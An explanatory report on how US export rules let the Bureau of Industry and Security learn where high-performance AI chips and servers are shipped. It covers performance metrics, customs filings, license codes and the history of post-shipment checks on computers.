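# How the US Government Learns Where High-Performance Chips Are Shipped: Export Reporting Rules and Their Limits

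## How US chip export controls work and what a report can show

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful computing chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the restrictions. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on trade in commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. BIS first controlled AI chips as a class in October 2022. When it widened the controls a year later, BIS (2023) said one reason was that China wanted such chips for AI models that would help it surpass the United States and its allies militarily.

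To enforce a restriction like this, BIS has to find out where chips went and who has them. It learns this mostly from documents that companies submit or keep on file. Several rules require such documents, each covering different sellers, goods and destinations, and a shipment that none of them covers can reach its buyer without BIS knowing.

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, uses "advanced SI semiconductors" for the same chips that its earlier rules call "AI" semiconductors. The term changed because President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

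### Chips and movements

An export, in the ordinary sense, is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, whether or not the goods move. For example, a company in Kuala Lumpur makes an in-country transfer if it sells a server to a neighboring company and the server stays in the same rack.

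BIS often requires a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers on the same terms, but its chances of noticing them differ a good deal. An export passes through a US port, where the shipper normally files a declaration. A reexport passes through foreign ports, and an in-country transfer may be recorded only in the books of the two companies involved.

BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number. The "advanced computing items" in question include high-performance chips, which fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards containing them, which fall under 4A090. Many servers fall under other numbers because of another feature, such as encryption, so BIS added entries ending in ".z" for them in 2023. A server with encryption and controlled chips might be 5A992.z, for example. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements*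 (2026) confirmed that its guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies applies to the ".z" goods as well as to bare chips.

So a seller cannot avoid the controls by installing the chip in a server. But servers make the chips harder to count. One server commonly holds eight AI chips, so a document listing 100 units under a server classification may represent 800 chips.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

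BIS decides which chips count as high-performance mainly by a figure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it runs an AI model. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Speeds on manufacturers' data sheets already include that doubling, so the calculation with those figures is trillions of operations per second times bit length.

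Take the H100, an AI chip that the US company Nvidia brought out in 2022. The fastest version performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The two results differ only by rounding. TPP multiplies by bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just by doing more operations on shorter numbers. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts as the chip's TPP.

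Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the EAR figure excludes them. "H100" is also the name of more than one product. The version on a standard plug-in card performs about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 12,100, about a quarter less. A record with only "H100" in the product field doesn't show which version it covers.

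Under the 2023 revision of 3A090, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a data center chip in the most tightly controlled group, paragraph "a". The H100 has more than three times that. TPP can also be added up across chips of different makes, so it is useful for judging whole installations. BIS used it this way in November 2026, when it set a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain overseas data centers. That is about 760 of the faster H100s, or 95 servers with eight apiece. TPP is a theoretical peak. It doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal in practice, or indicate whether a chip is switched on.

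### When US law applies to a chip made abroad

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100, and an H100 can travel from Taiwan to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States. US law still applies to it because the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods that foreign companies make with US technology.

The rule for AI chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has a product test and a destination test. A chip with one of the advanced computing classifications can meet the product test in either of two ways. It can be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it can come from a plant if the plant or a "major component" of it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine based on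 listed US technology can therefore bring all of a production line's AI chips under US rules.

The destination test used to depend on certain groups of countries and on whether the buyer had a Chinese or similar parent company. BIS made the test worldwide in January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 even though it repealed most of the rule that had introduced that scope.

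This gives BIS authority over nearly every leading AI chip, but BIS doesn't automatically receive information about their sale. BIS describes the items and activities under its jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR," but selling such an item may not require a license. When it doesn't, a sale from Taiwan to Norway, for example, can be fully subject to US law without anyone sending a document to the US government. A foreign seller may ask its supplier for a certificate stating that the foreign direct product rule could apply to the goods, but the certificate is voluntary and goes to the seller, not to BIS.

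### Where the chip is going, and who owns the buyer

Whether a seller needs a license depends partly on the destination. Since November 19, 2026, the license requirement has again covered countries in three of the EAR's country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but the license requirement there doesn't apply to buyers with US headquarters or a US parent if the seller reports the transaction.

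The other ground for a license is ownership. A seller needs a license to supply any company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there, wherever the company itself operates. BIS introduced this requirement, which can be called the headquarters rule, on November 17, 2023. It restated the requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether it still applied after the government decided to stop enforcing a later rule.

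Suppose two cloud companies, one Irish-owned and the other with an ultimate parent in Shenzhen, rent space in the same building in Dublin and order the same servers. The seller needs a license only for the order from the company with the Shenzhen parent. A customs officer could not tell the two orders apart by the crate, the route or the delivery address.

The seller has to work it out from the buyer's ownership, which can run through several holding companies in several countries. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats a customer's refusal to disclose its headquarters as a red flag, a sign of possible evasion that the seller should investigate. Many of the prohibitions depend on what the seller knows, and BIS warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding information. Much of the system therefore depends on private companies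 questioning their customers and recording the answers.

### From the designer to the data center

It helps to follow a single H100 and see what each company along the way would be in a position to tell BIS.

Nvidia designs the chip in California and knows exactly what it can do, so it is the natural party to calculate the TPP and settle the classification. It also knows how many chips it has ordered and who its direct customers are. Many of those customers are server makers or distributors, and Nvidia depends largely on what they tell it about where the chips go next.

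TSMC is a foundry, which the EAR calls a "front-end fabricator". It makes the circuits on silicon wafers from another company's design. A foundry knows its design customer and how many wafers it has processed, but it ordinarily has no reason to know who will buy the finished product, and it may not even know what the product is. BIS's *Part 743*, the portion of the EAR on special reporting, requires a foundry to give a chip's model number only "if known" in the quarterly reports that BIS introduced for foundries in 2025.

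The next step is packaging. A packager cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each one with its memory in a protective package, and tests it. Independent packagers are known as OSATs ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), though TSMC itself does much of this work for the H100. Some chips fail, so nobody has a reliable count of working chips before this stage. BIS wrote *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) for foundries and packagers, which must comply with controls that depend on what the chip is and whom it is for, even though they are far removed from the final buyer.

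The server maker then installs the H100, usually with seven others, in a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. If the maker keeps good records, it can match each chip's serial number to the server's. This helps with later inspections, because an inspector can read the label on a server far more easily than the markings on a chip inside it.

A server maker may sell straight to a data center or go through a distributor. The distributor knows its customer, who may be another reseller. BIS advises sellers to ask whether a customer will use the goods, keep them in stock, resell them (and to whom) or rent out their computing power. When a distributor is buying for stock, there may be no end user to name yet. The distributor can fill in every form honestly in March and then sell in June to a company not named on any of them.

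The data center operator knows which rack the server is in and who pays to use it. That customer can be on a different continent from the server. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So for years, a company in Beijing could rent H100s in a third country even when selling it the same chips would have required a license. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals for large amounts of computing power.

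Companies at the start of the supply chain know the chip's model best, and those at the end know the user best, so a company in the middle may not know both. BIS's red flags for diversion (the movement of a chip to a forbidden buyer, place or use) reflect this, and mostly concern the customer. They include a buyer with almost no online presence, a reported end user whose address is that of a law office or shipping company, and a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. BIS suggests that sellers get written confirmation from the data center and, as a best practice, visit the site or send an independent auditor. These are recommendations, and a seller who follows them keeps the results in its own files.

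### Four ways the government obtains information

**License applications.** When a sale needs a license, the seller has to describe it to BIS and wait for permission. BIS can ask for a lot of information at this stage because it can refuse the license. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for instance, requires applicants selling certain chips to China to give information about remote users and laboratory testing. But an application describes a planned sale, so it doesn't show whether a company licensed to ship 10,000 chips went on to ship all of them, 6,000, or none.

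**Notices before shipment.** The EAR contain license exceptions, which let a seller ship without an individual license if it meets certain conditions. One of them, Notified Advanced Computing, dates from 2023 and requires advance notice. The seller tells BIS about the sale before shipping, so here too BIS learns what a company intends to ship. BIS has 25 days to review the sale. A legal commentary on JD Supra cautioned companies against treating approval as routine, because BIS can still demand a full license application if it has national security concerns.

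**Reports after shipment** are better evidence of where chips went because they describe shipments that have already happened, but they come too late to stop the sale. Their contents and deadlines vary widely, with some due a few weeks after the shipment and others several months after.

Exporters must keep records of their transactions, generally for five years, and produce them if the government asks. These records often contain the best information, including contracts, serial numbers, emails, and the customer's statement about who would use the machines. BIS doesn't see them until it has a reason to ask and knows which company to approach. Both can be difficult when a foreign reseller is two or three sales removed from the original exporter.

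A single sale can involve all four, or only the last. The customs declaration for goods leaving the United States is also a kind of advance notice, but BIS does not normally have to approve it before the goods leave.

### What to ask of a report

"BIS receives a report" can mean almost anything, from a country name twice a year to a list of serial numbers with street addresses. The following questions separate the useful reports from the rest:

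- Which model is it, and how many? A classification number covers many products of very different power, and a count of servers is not a count of chips.
- Who holds the chips? The company named as receiving the goods (the "ultimate consignee") may differ from the company that will use them (the "end user"), and either may have a parent elsewhere.
- Where are they? A country is much weaker than an address, and a delivery address may be a warehouse.
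- Who uses them? In a data center that rents out computing power, this means the tenants.
- As of what date was all this true? Most documents describe the day of sale or shipment, and chips stay useful for years afterward.
- Who vouches for it? A seller repeating what a buyer told it is weaker evidence than a US official or independent auditor who has been to the site.

As of March 2026, Part 743 included two older reporting requirements for other goods, which differ widely in the detail they require. Exporters of some sensitive items report twice a year under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on arms and dual-use trade. For each export, they give the classification number, the number of units and the destination country, but not the model, customer or address. They don't have to report reexports.

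Exporters of certain thermal imaging cameras also report twice a year, on shipments of more than 100 cameras sent without an individual license, mostly to friendly countries. They must give the date of each shipment, the name and contact details of the recipient or end user, the number of cameras of each model, and the serial number of every camera that has one. An official who found a camera in the wrong place could use the report to trace it to its first foreign buyer, but not to find out whom that buyer sold it to.

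## What customs declarations record about chip exports

Unlike these special reports, which cover narrow classes of goods, a customs declaration covers almost anything of value that leaves the United States, including AI chips. Its formal name is Electronic Export Information (EEI), and companies file it in the Automated Export System (AES), a government database. The Census Bureau, which is part of the Department of Commerce like BIS, writes most of the filing rules because it compiles US trade statistics from the data. BIS also uses the filings to enforce export controls, so it has to work with a form that the Census Bureau designed largely to measure trade.

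### Who files, and when

The US seller usually files the EEI itself or has a freight forwarder do it. *Purpose and definitions*, the opening part of the Census Bureau's trade regulations on eCFR, requires the filer to be physically in the United States. A foreign buyer that arranges its own transport must therefore appoint a US agent, and the seller gives that agent the details of the goods.

The company responsible for filing the EEI sometimes knows very little about the chips. Suppose a Taiwanese company imports servers into California, stores them in a warehouse for six weeks and then sells them abroad unaltered. The customs broker or the warehouse operator can then be responsible for the EEI. When the Census Bureau proposed clearer rules for such cases, five commenters warned that brokers and warehouse operators might not know enough about the goods or the export controls on them. The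 bureau agreed in its *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025) and clarified that these companies could use information from the other parties to the sale.

The EEI is due two hours before scheduled departure for air freight, 24 hours before loading for sea freight, and one hour before the truck reaches the border for road freight. AES issues a transaction number when it accepts a filing, and the carrier must not load the cargo without proof of filing or a valid reason for its absence. Some approved exporters may file up to five days after departure, but not for shipments that need a BIS license.

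Exporters generally have to file if the goods under one tariff code in a shipment are worth more than $2,500. A single data center chip costs many times that, so the threshold seldom exempts chip shipments. Section 758.1 of the EAR also requires filing regardless of value if the shipment needs a license, if a party to it is on BIS's Unverified List (foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm), or, with a narrow exception, if it contains goods on the US control list and is going to China, Russia or Venezuela.

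Canada is a more important exception. A US company that sells AI servers to a Canadian data center normally files no EEI if the sale needs no license. It may still have to file if the servers are passing through Canada to a third country.

### A specimen filing for 20 AI servers

Suppose a company in Fremont, California sells 20 servers, each with eight H100s, to a Malaysian-owned data center operator in Johor. Since November 19, 2026, this sale has needed a license. The main entries in the EEI might look like this:

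| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exporter | Company name, address in Fremont, tax number |
| Date and port of export | December 14, 2026; San Francisco airport |
| Ultimate consignee | Data center operator, street address in Johor |
| Consignee type | Direct consumer |
| Country of ultimate destination | Malaysia |
| Tariff code | Ten digits beginning 8471.50 (computer processing units) |
| Classification number | 5A992 |
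| Description | .z COMPUTER SERVER WITH 8 H100 PROCESSORS |
| Quantity | 20 |
| Value | $6,000,000 |
| License code | C30 (BIS license) |
| License number | The number BIS gave the license |

The tariff code and classification number do little on their own to identify AI servers, because ordinary office servers can have the same tariff code and 5A992 also covers everyday products with encryption. BIS therefore requires exporters to begin the description with ".z" if the goods contain chips in the controlled performance range. Officials can then find AI servers by searching AES for those two characters.

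The quantity is 20 because the exporter counts in the tariff code's unit, here the server. The declaration has no separate field for the model, so an official can work out that the shipment contains 160 chips only because this exporter put "8 H100" in the description. For goods under license, the description must match the license, so it is as specific as the license. For other goods, it must be detailed enough to confirm the tariff code and, where relevant, to ensure compliance with a license exception. "Computer server", after the ".z", could be enough for an unlicensed sale.

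The description field is also limited to 45 characters, and the description in the specimen uses 41. A commenter asked for a longer field in the 2025 revision, but the Census Bureau replied that this would require major reprogramming.

An official could suspect AI hardware from the declared value, even if the exporter had left out the ".z". Six million dollars for 20 machines is $300,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. But prices change, and servers with different chips can cost similar amounts, so the official can't reliably tell the exact model from the value.

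The classification number for bare chips would be 3A090, which doesn't show whether they belong in paragraph "a" or in a less tightly controlled one. According to *EAR Amendments and AES*, a BIS slide presentation by Bruse, Mooney and Kawasaki, BIS requires exporters to state the paragraph on the commercial invoice. However, the invoice goes to the buyer.

### The consignee and the end user

In the specimen, the company that receives the servers will also run them. If the buyer were a distributor, the exporter might not know who would eventually use the machines. Under eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, a distributor buying for stock is the ultimate consignee, and the exporter marks its type as "Reseller". The other types are "Direct Consumer", "Government Entity" and "Other/Unknown".

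BIS can infer from a "Reseller" entry that the servers will probably move again, but it won't necessarily receive more information. The exporter has to correct the EEI if it was wrong, but doesn't have to update it when the distributor later sells the goods, because the field covers what the exporter knew at the time of export.

During the 2025 revision, a commenter suggested that the Census Bureau create a field for the end user if it wanted that information. The bureau declined, saying the consignee field already met its statistical needs. BIS would have had more use for the new field than the bureau.

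The same revision removed wording that tied the consignees in the EEI to those on the export license. The bureau explained that the "ultimate consignee" in the EEI may be the "end user" on the license, while the license's "ultimate consignee" may be the "intermediate consignee" in the EEI. An official who matches the two documents by these labels could compare two different companies.

Customs declarations also have no field for the consignee's parent company, even though the headquarters rule depends on it. The closest entry is the "related party" indicator, which shows whether the US exporter and the consignee have an ownership link of at least 10 percent. A company in Dublin with a parent in Shenzhen would be marked "no" unless it also had such a link to the US exporter. To identify the parent, BIS would have to recognize the company's name or look up its owners elsewhere.

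### How a license code ties a shipment to a permission

The exporter must also enter a code for the legal basis of the shipment. This is often the most useful entry for BIS because it can link the shipment to a document BIS already has.

**C30** is for shipments under a BIS license. The exporter adds the license number, which BIS can use to look up the end user and the terms it approved. AES also subtracts each shipment from the license, so BIS can track how much of an approved sale has left the country. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which operates AES, announced in *Update to AESTIR Appendix A* that from September 25, 2026 the system would reject filings that exceeded 110 percent of the license's value. Until then, AES only asked the filer to verify the entry. The check measures the dollar value of shipments, not the number of chips.

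**C33** means that no license is required. An exporter might use it for the same 20 servers if they were going to a Norwegian-owned data center in Norway. BIS has no earlier application to compare with the filing, only the exporter's conclusion that the destination, the buyer and the buyer's parent were all acceptable.

**C67** is for shipments to China and similar destinations under the license exception Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter enters the confirmation number (an "A" followed by six digits) that BIS issued for the advance notice. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024) describes the code, which became available in AES in March 2024. AES accepts C67 for any country because a Chinese-owned buyer can be anywhere. The exporter of the 20 servers in the specimen could not use this exception because it excludes data center products as powerful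 as the H100.

**C68** covers related shipments that need no advance notice. It originally shared a name with C67, but in April 2024 BIS split the exception in two and called the second part Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). Since August 2024, exporters have entered "ACA" where the confirmation number would go, according to *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024). BIS cannot use that entry to find any earlier document about the sale.

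AES checks some of these entries automatically. For instance, it rejects a C67 or C68 filing if the classification number is not on the list for that code. But it cannot determine whether the shipment was legal. Under the 2024 instructions, AES accepted C68 for destinations in Country Group D:5, which includes China, although the exception covered only transfers within those countries, not exports to them. BIS amended the part of the EAR on license exceptions again in November 2026, so an exporter needs to check the current terms, not just whether AES accepts the code.

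### No field for an individual chip

The EEI has no field for the serial number of a chip or a server. The transaction number identifies the filing, and an air waybill or container number identifies the transport. Inspectors who found an H100 in Shenzhen could not look up its serial number in AES to find the shipment that took it out of the United States. They would first need the manufacturer's sales records, and then each later seller's.

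Exporters do have to identify some other goods one by one. The exporter of a used car has to report its vehicle identification number, or another product number if it has none. For certain temporary exports of firearms, BIS requires the manufacturer, model, caliber and serial number of each weapon. AES can therefore collect serial numbers, though its description field is far too short to list them for a shipment of 160 chips. For some other computers, BIS has asked for serial numbers in a separate report after shipment, under its *Special Reporting and Notification*.

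### Who can see the filings

Several agencies can see EEI for export control purposes, including BIS, CBP, the State Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, authorized agencies may use it to detect, investigate and prosecute violations. Other agencies use it for statistics.

Federal law exempts the filings from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce, or an official acting for the Secretary, decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The filings contain customers' names and the prices they paid, which would be useful to competitors. Researchers and journalists therefore normally work with published totals, which don't distinguish one company's servers from another's.

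The rule also forbids the exporter from giving the official filing to a foreign person or government. If Malaysian customs officers were investigating the 20 servers, the company in Fremont could not send them its EEI unless the Secretary authorized the release. It could still show them its own invoices and contracts.

BIS compliance staff review AES records. According to Bruse and colleagues, the staff look at the country of destination, value, classification number and description, among other entries. They could use these to notice a consignee that bought nothing until last month and has since received $50 million of servers, or to choose a company for an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry by US officials. AES can also help officials stop a suspicious shipment, but with air freight they may have only two hours before the plane leaves.

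BIS can use the same data to count goods. It uses AES data to compile reports on firearms exports for the United Nations and the Wassenaar Arrangement, without asking exporters for more information. It could count ".z" goods in much the same way, though the total would combine servers of different sizes and leave out everything shipped from abroad.

An EEI filing is also a statement to the US government, and a false one may violate the EAR. If an exporter knowingly named a data center in Johor as the recipient of servers bound for somewhere else, prosecutors can use the filing as evidence against the exporter even when they can't find the chips.

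### Servers that never enter the United States

Now suppose a Taiwanese company builds the same 20 servers in Taiwan and ships them straight to Johor. The foreign direct product rule makes the servers subject to US law, and the company needs a BIS license for the sale, but nobody files an EEI.

Federal regulations require an EEI for goods sent to foreign countries from the United States, Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands or a US foreign trade zone (a special customs area at or near a port), so the requirement does not cover this shipment from Taiwan. Section 758.1 of the EAR refers to "exports", and this shipment is a reexport. The Taiwanese company also could not file from its own offices, because the filer has to be in the United States.

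The regulations also exclude the servers from filing if they travel through an American airport without entering the country for consumption or warehousing, because they are then "in transit". If the company first imports them into a US warehouse, it or another responsible party must file an EEI for the onward journey.

BIS would know of the planned sale from the license application, but it would not get the running total that AES keeps for licensed exports, because there would be no filings to subtract. To learn how many servers had gone to Johor, BIS would need an inspection or a report from the seller. If the buyer in Johor had a US parent, BIS would instead get the report that replaces the license. Morrison Foerster points out that foreign companies must also file this report when they reexport the goods. The customs services of Taiwan and Malaysia have their own records of the shipment,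 but BIS does not receive them automatically.

Trade statistics give only a rough idea of how much of the AI server business this affects. Countries share tariff codes only up to six digits, and the code that includes AI servers, 8471.50, also covers ordinary ones. Subtracting recorded US exports to Malaysia from Malaysia's total imports under that code would leave a figure that still includes both kinds of server. The figure would also miss chips and circuit boards that companies ship under other codes for assembly in Malaysia.

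The location of the factories is a better guide. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble much of the world's supply of AI servers in Taiwan and in countries such as Mexico, although some assembly takes place in the United States. The United States imports many of the servers assembled abroad for its own data centers. Most AI servers installed in other countries probably arrive without an EEI, but a more exact percentage would be a guess.

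### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia's accounts show why "destination" needs a definition. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on January 26, 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, or 18 percent of its $130.5 billion total. If that revenue all came from chips used in Singapore, a city-state of about six million people would be one of the world's largest users of AI chips.

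But the figure was based on where Nvidia sent the bill. In the same report, Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue, or less than $2.6 billion. So Nvidia billed customers in Singapore at least $21 billion for products it delivered elsewhere.

Neither number shows where the chips ran. Nvidia may deliver them to a server maker in Taiwan, which may send the finished machines to Texas or Johor. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that US-based customers accounted for more than 99 percent of the data center computing revenue billed to Singapore. That figure reflects where the customers are based, but an American cloud company can install its servers in Malaysia and rent them to a customer in a third country.

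The $23.7 billion is therefore not evidence that Singapore was a smuggling route, but the low shipping figure of $2.6 billion doesn't rule out smuggling. At $300,000 each, that amount would buy more than 8,600 servers like those in the specimen, and a buyer can divert chips from any country where Nvidia delivers them.

The destination on an EEI is the country the goods are going to, even if the bill goes elsewhere. If the company in Fremont invoices a Singapore office for servers going to Johor, it enters Malaysia as the destination. The regulations define the country of ultimate destination as the one where the goods will be "consumed, further processed, stored, or manufactured", as far as the US party knows at the time of export. A country where the goods are only kept in a warehouse can therefore count. The eCFR text calls for special care before naming Singapore or any of seven other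 places that companies often use for transshipment: Canada, Mexico, Panama, Hong Kong, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands. An exporter that knows the servers will go on to another country must name that country. If it doesn't know, it can correctly enter Singapore, even if the distributor there sends the servers abroad the following week.

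## Post-shipment reports on high-performance computers

For a small group of goods, BIS asks for the serial numbers that a customs declaration leaves out. Under section 743.2 of the EAR, companies that export high-performance computers to "Computer Tier 3" countries must report each shipment to BIS afterward. The requirement dates from the late 1990s, when Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit such computers abroad and check who was using them.

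### Unlicensed sales to Russia and China

In 1996 the Clinton administration dropped the license requirement for most civilian sales of high-performance computers and sorted countries into four tiers of increasing concern. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt. The United States banned nearly all computer sales to the seven countries in Tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea.

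The administration measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter selling to a Tier 3 country needed a license for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or might be helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, and above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. For computers between those two speeds, the exporter alone judged which kind of buyer it had, and therefore whether it needed a license.

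In 1997, several computers were shipped without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). GAO (then the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office) audits federal agencies for Congress. Concern about unlicensed sales to the two countries had also prompted an earlier GAO audit, *Export Controls* (1998).

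Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in Tier 3. The department passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. If none did, an automated system called STELA confirmed that the sale could go ahead, under the procedures in the Federal Register (1998).

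The agencies reviewed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, more than half of them for China. They let 828 sales proceed and objected to 101, and the department sent back nine as incomplete. Of the 101 sales that needed a license, the department approved 16, denied six and returned 79 applications without action, which in effect blocked those sales. In some of those cases the exporter gave up on the license and sold the buyer a computer slower than 2,000 MTOPS.

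Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had previously received American computers without a license. GAO saw this as evidence that the notices worked. The Commerce Department replied that the nine cases amounted to only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Under the old system, however, the other agencies had no chance to object to any of those exports.

### How many computers inspectors visited

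The act also required the department to check every computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS that was exported from the United States to a Tier 3 country, with or without a license. This check is called a post-shipment verification. The department must send Congress a yearly list of these exports, giving the destination, date, intended user and use, and the result of each check. The statute, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1213*, also requires the department to explain why it did not make a check, if any were missed.

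Teams of two agents flew out for two or three weeks at a time, and commercial officers at US embassies made other visits. In the first year after the act became law, they completed checks on about a quarter of the computers:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
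| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China received nearly half of the exported computers, and the department completed one check there. Outside China, it checked 103 of 199 computers, or 52 percent, and the act set no deadline for checking the rest.

Chinese authorities, citing sovereignty, refused visits to the 105 computers that had arrived before June 1998. That month the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry reached a nonbinding arrangement that allowed visits under certain conditions, including an end-user certificate issued by the Chinese government for the buyer. Exporters then shipped another 82 computers without certificates, partly because the department didn't require them until February 1999. The department could not visit those computers either. Requests for the last three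 visits were still pending.

The department told GAO that asking to see the older computers would be futile and a poor use of its staff. GAO answered that the law required visits to all of them.

By 2004, BIS was telling exporters that the Chinese government would not issue certificates for companies that were not legal entities under Chinese law. For those sales, the exporter had to submit a form instead. Access was also a problem in a later program that let approved Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licenses. The companies agreed to possible on-site reviews, but GAO found that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on how to conduct them, eWeek reported.

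### What the visits could establish

The department's guidelines for a visit required officials to record the computer's serial number, find out whether anyone had upgraded it, and get a new address and contact if the owner had sold it. Officials also asked whether anyone could use the computer remotely, and for what purpose. They looked for signs of military ownership, including security that seemed too strict for a commercial site.

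The department reported to Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. But another check had found that a distributor sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of US rules. The department was still investigating and had not counted that check as complete. If suspicious cases take longer to finish, favorable results from completed checks are weak evidence of compliance.

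A favorable visit also showed only where the computer was that day. An inspector could confirm that a machine was in a university basement but would have trouble finding out what it had calculated the month before. GAO said in May 2000 testimony, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that the visits were important for detecting and deterring physical diversion but, as traditionally conducted, did not verify how the computers were used. GAO was no more confident in January 2004, when it wrote in the title of a report, listed in LegiStorm's *Dual use technologies*, that such checks provided "limited assurance" of proper use.

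The Commerce Department complained that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, because computers were getting faster and cheaper and more of them would pass that threshold each year. It also said the visits took agents away from investigations. GAO was skeptical because the department could not say when visiting them all would become impossible, or name any other check it had skipped for lack of staff.

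The department was right about the trend. In July 1999 the administration raised the license threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS and announced that advance notices would start at 6,500. A second GAO report titled *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's justification to Congress did not fully meet the legal requirements. The threshold for visits stayed at 2,000, so inspectors still had to visit computers that exporters would soon be able to sell without notice. Under the current statute, a new threshold for notices also applies to visits.

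By then Congress had passed laws on notices, licenses, thresholds and visits, and some critics argued that these measures had not been effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* noted.

### What an exporter must report

Inspectors depend on the exporter to tell them where a computer is so that they can visit it. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, was already revising the paperwork in November 1998, in *Exports of High Performance Computers; Post-shipment Verification Reporting Procedures* (1998). The present section 743.2 dates from 2006.

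Suppose the company in Fremont sells its 20 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center in Abu Dhabi instead of Johor. The United Arab Emirates is in Tier 3. Following the list of required information in eCFR's *High performance computers*, the report would look like this:

| Required information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exporter | Company name, address in Fremont, telephone number |
| License number | The number BIS gave the license |
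| Date of export | December 14, 2026 |
| End user | Data center operator, street address in Abu Dhabi, telephone number, name of a contact |
| Carrier | Name of the airline |
| Air waybill number | The airline's number for the shipment |
| Goods | 20 servers, with the model number, the serial numbers and the performance level |
| Certification | Signature and date |

A post-shipment report is much better evidence than the customs declaration. The exporter has to name the end user, not just a consignee who may be a distributor, and provide a contact an inspector can call. If investigators later found one of the servers in Shenzhen, BIS could search for its serial number and learn who was supposed to have it. Investigators could also use the waybill number to ask the airline where it had delivered the crate.

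The report is due by the last day of the month after the export, in this case January 31, 2027. This gives an exporter between one and two months, depending on the day the goods leave. The exporter must send the report by courier to the Commerce Department in Washington. If the goods are going to China, the report must include the number of the Chinese end-user certificate.

The serial numbers identify the servers, so BIS would need the manufacturer's records to trace one of the 160 chips if someone removed it. The exporter certifies only that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and doesn't have to send another if the data center sells the servers in March. The form also doesn't cover the end user's parent company or the customers who rent the computing power, although inspectors were asking about remote users in 1998.

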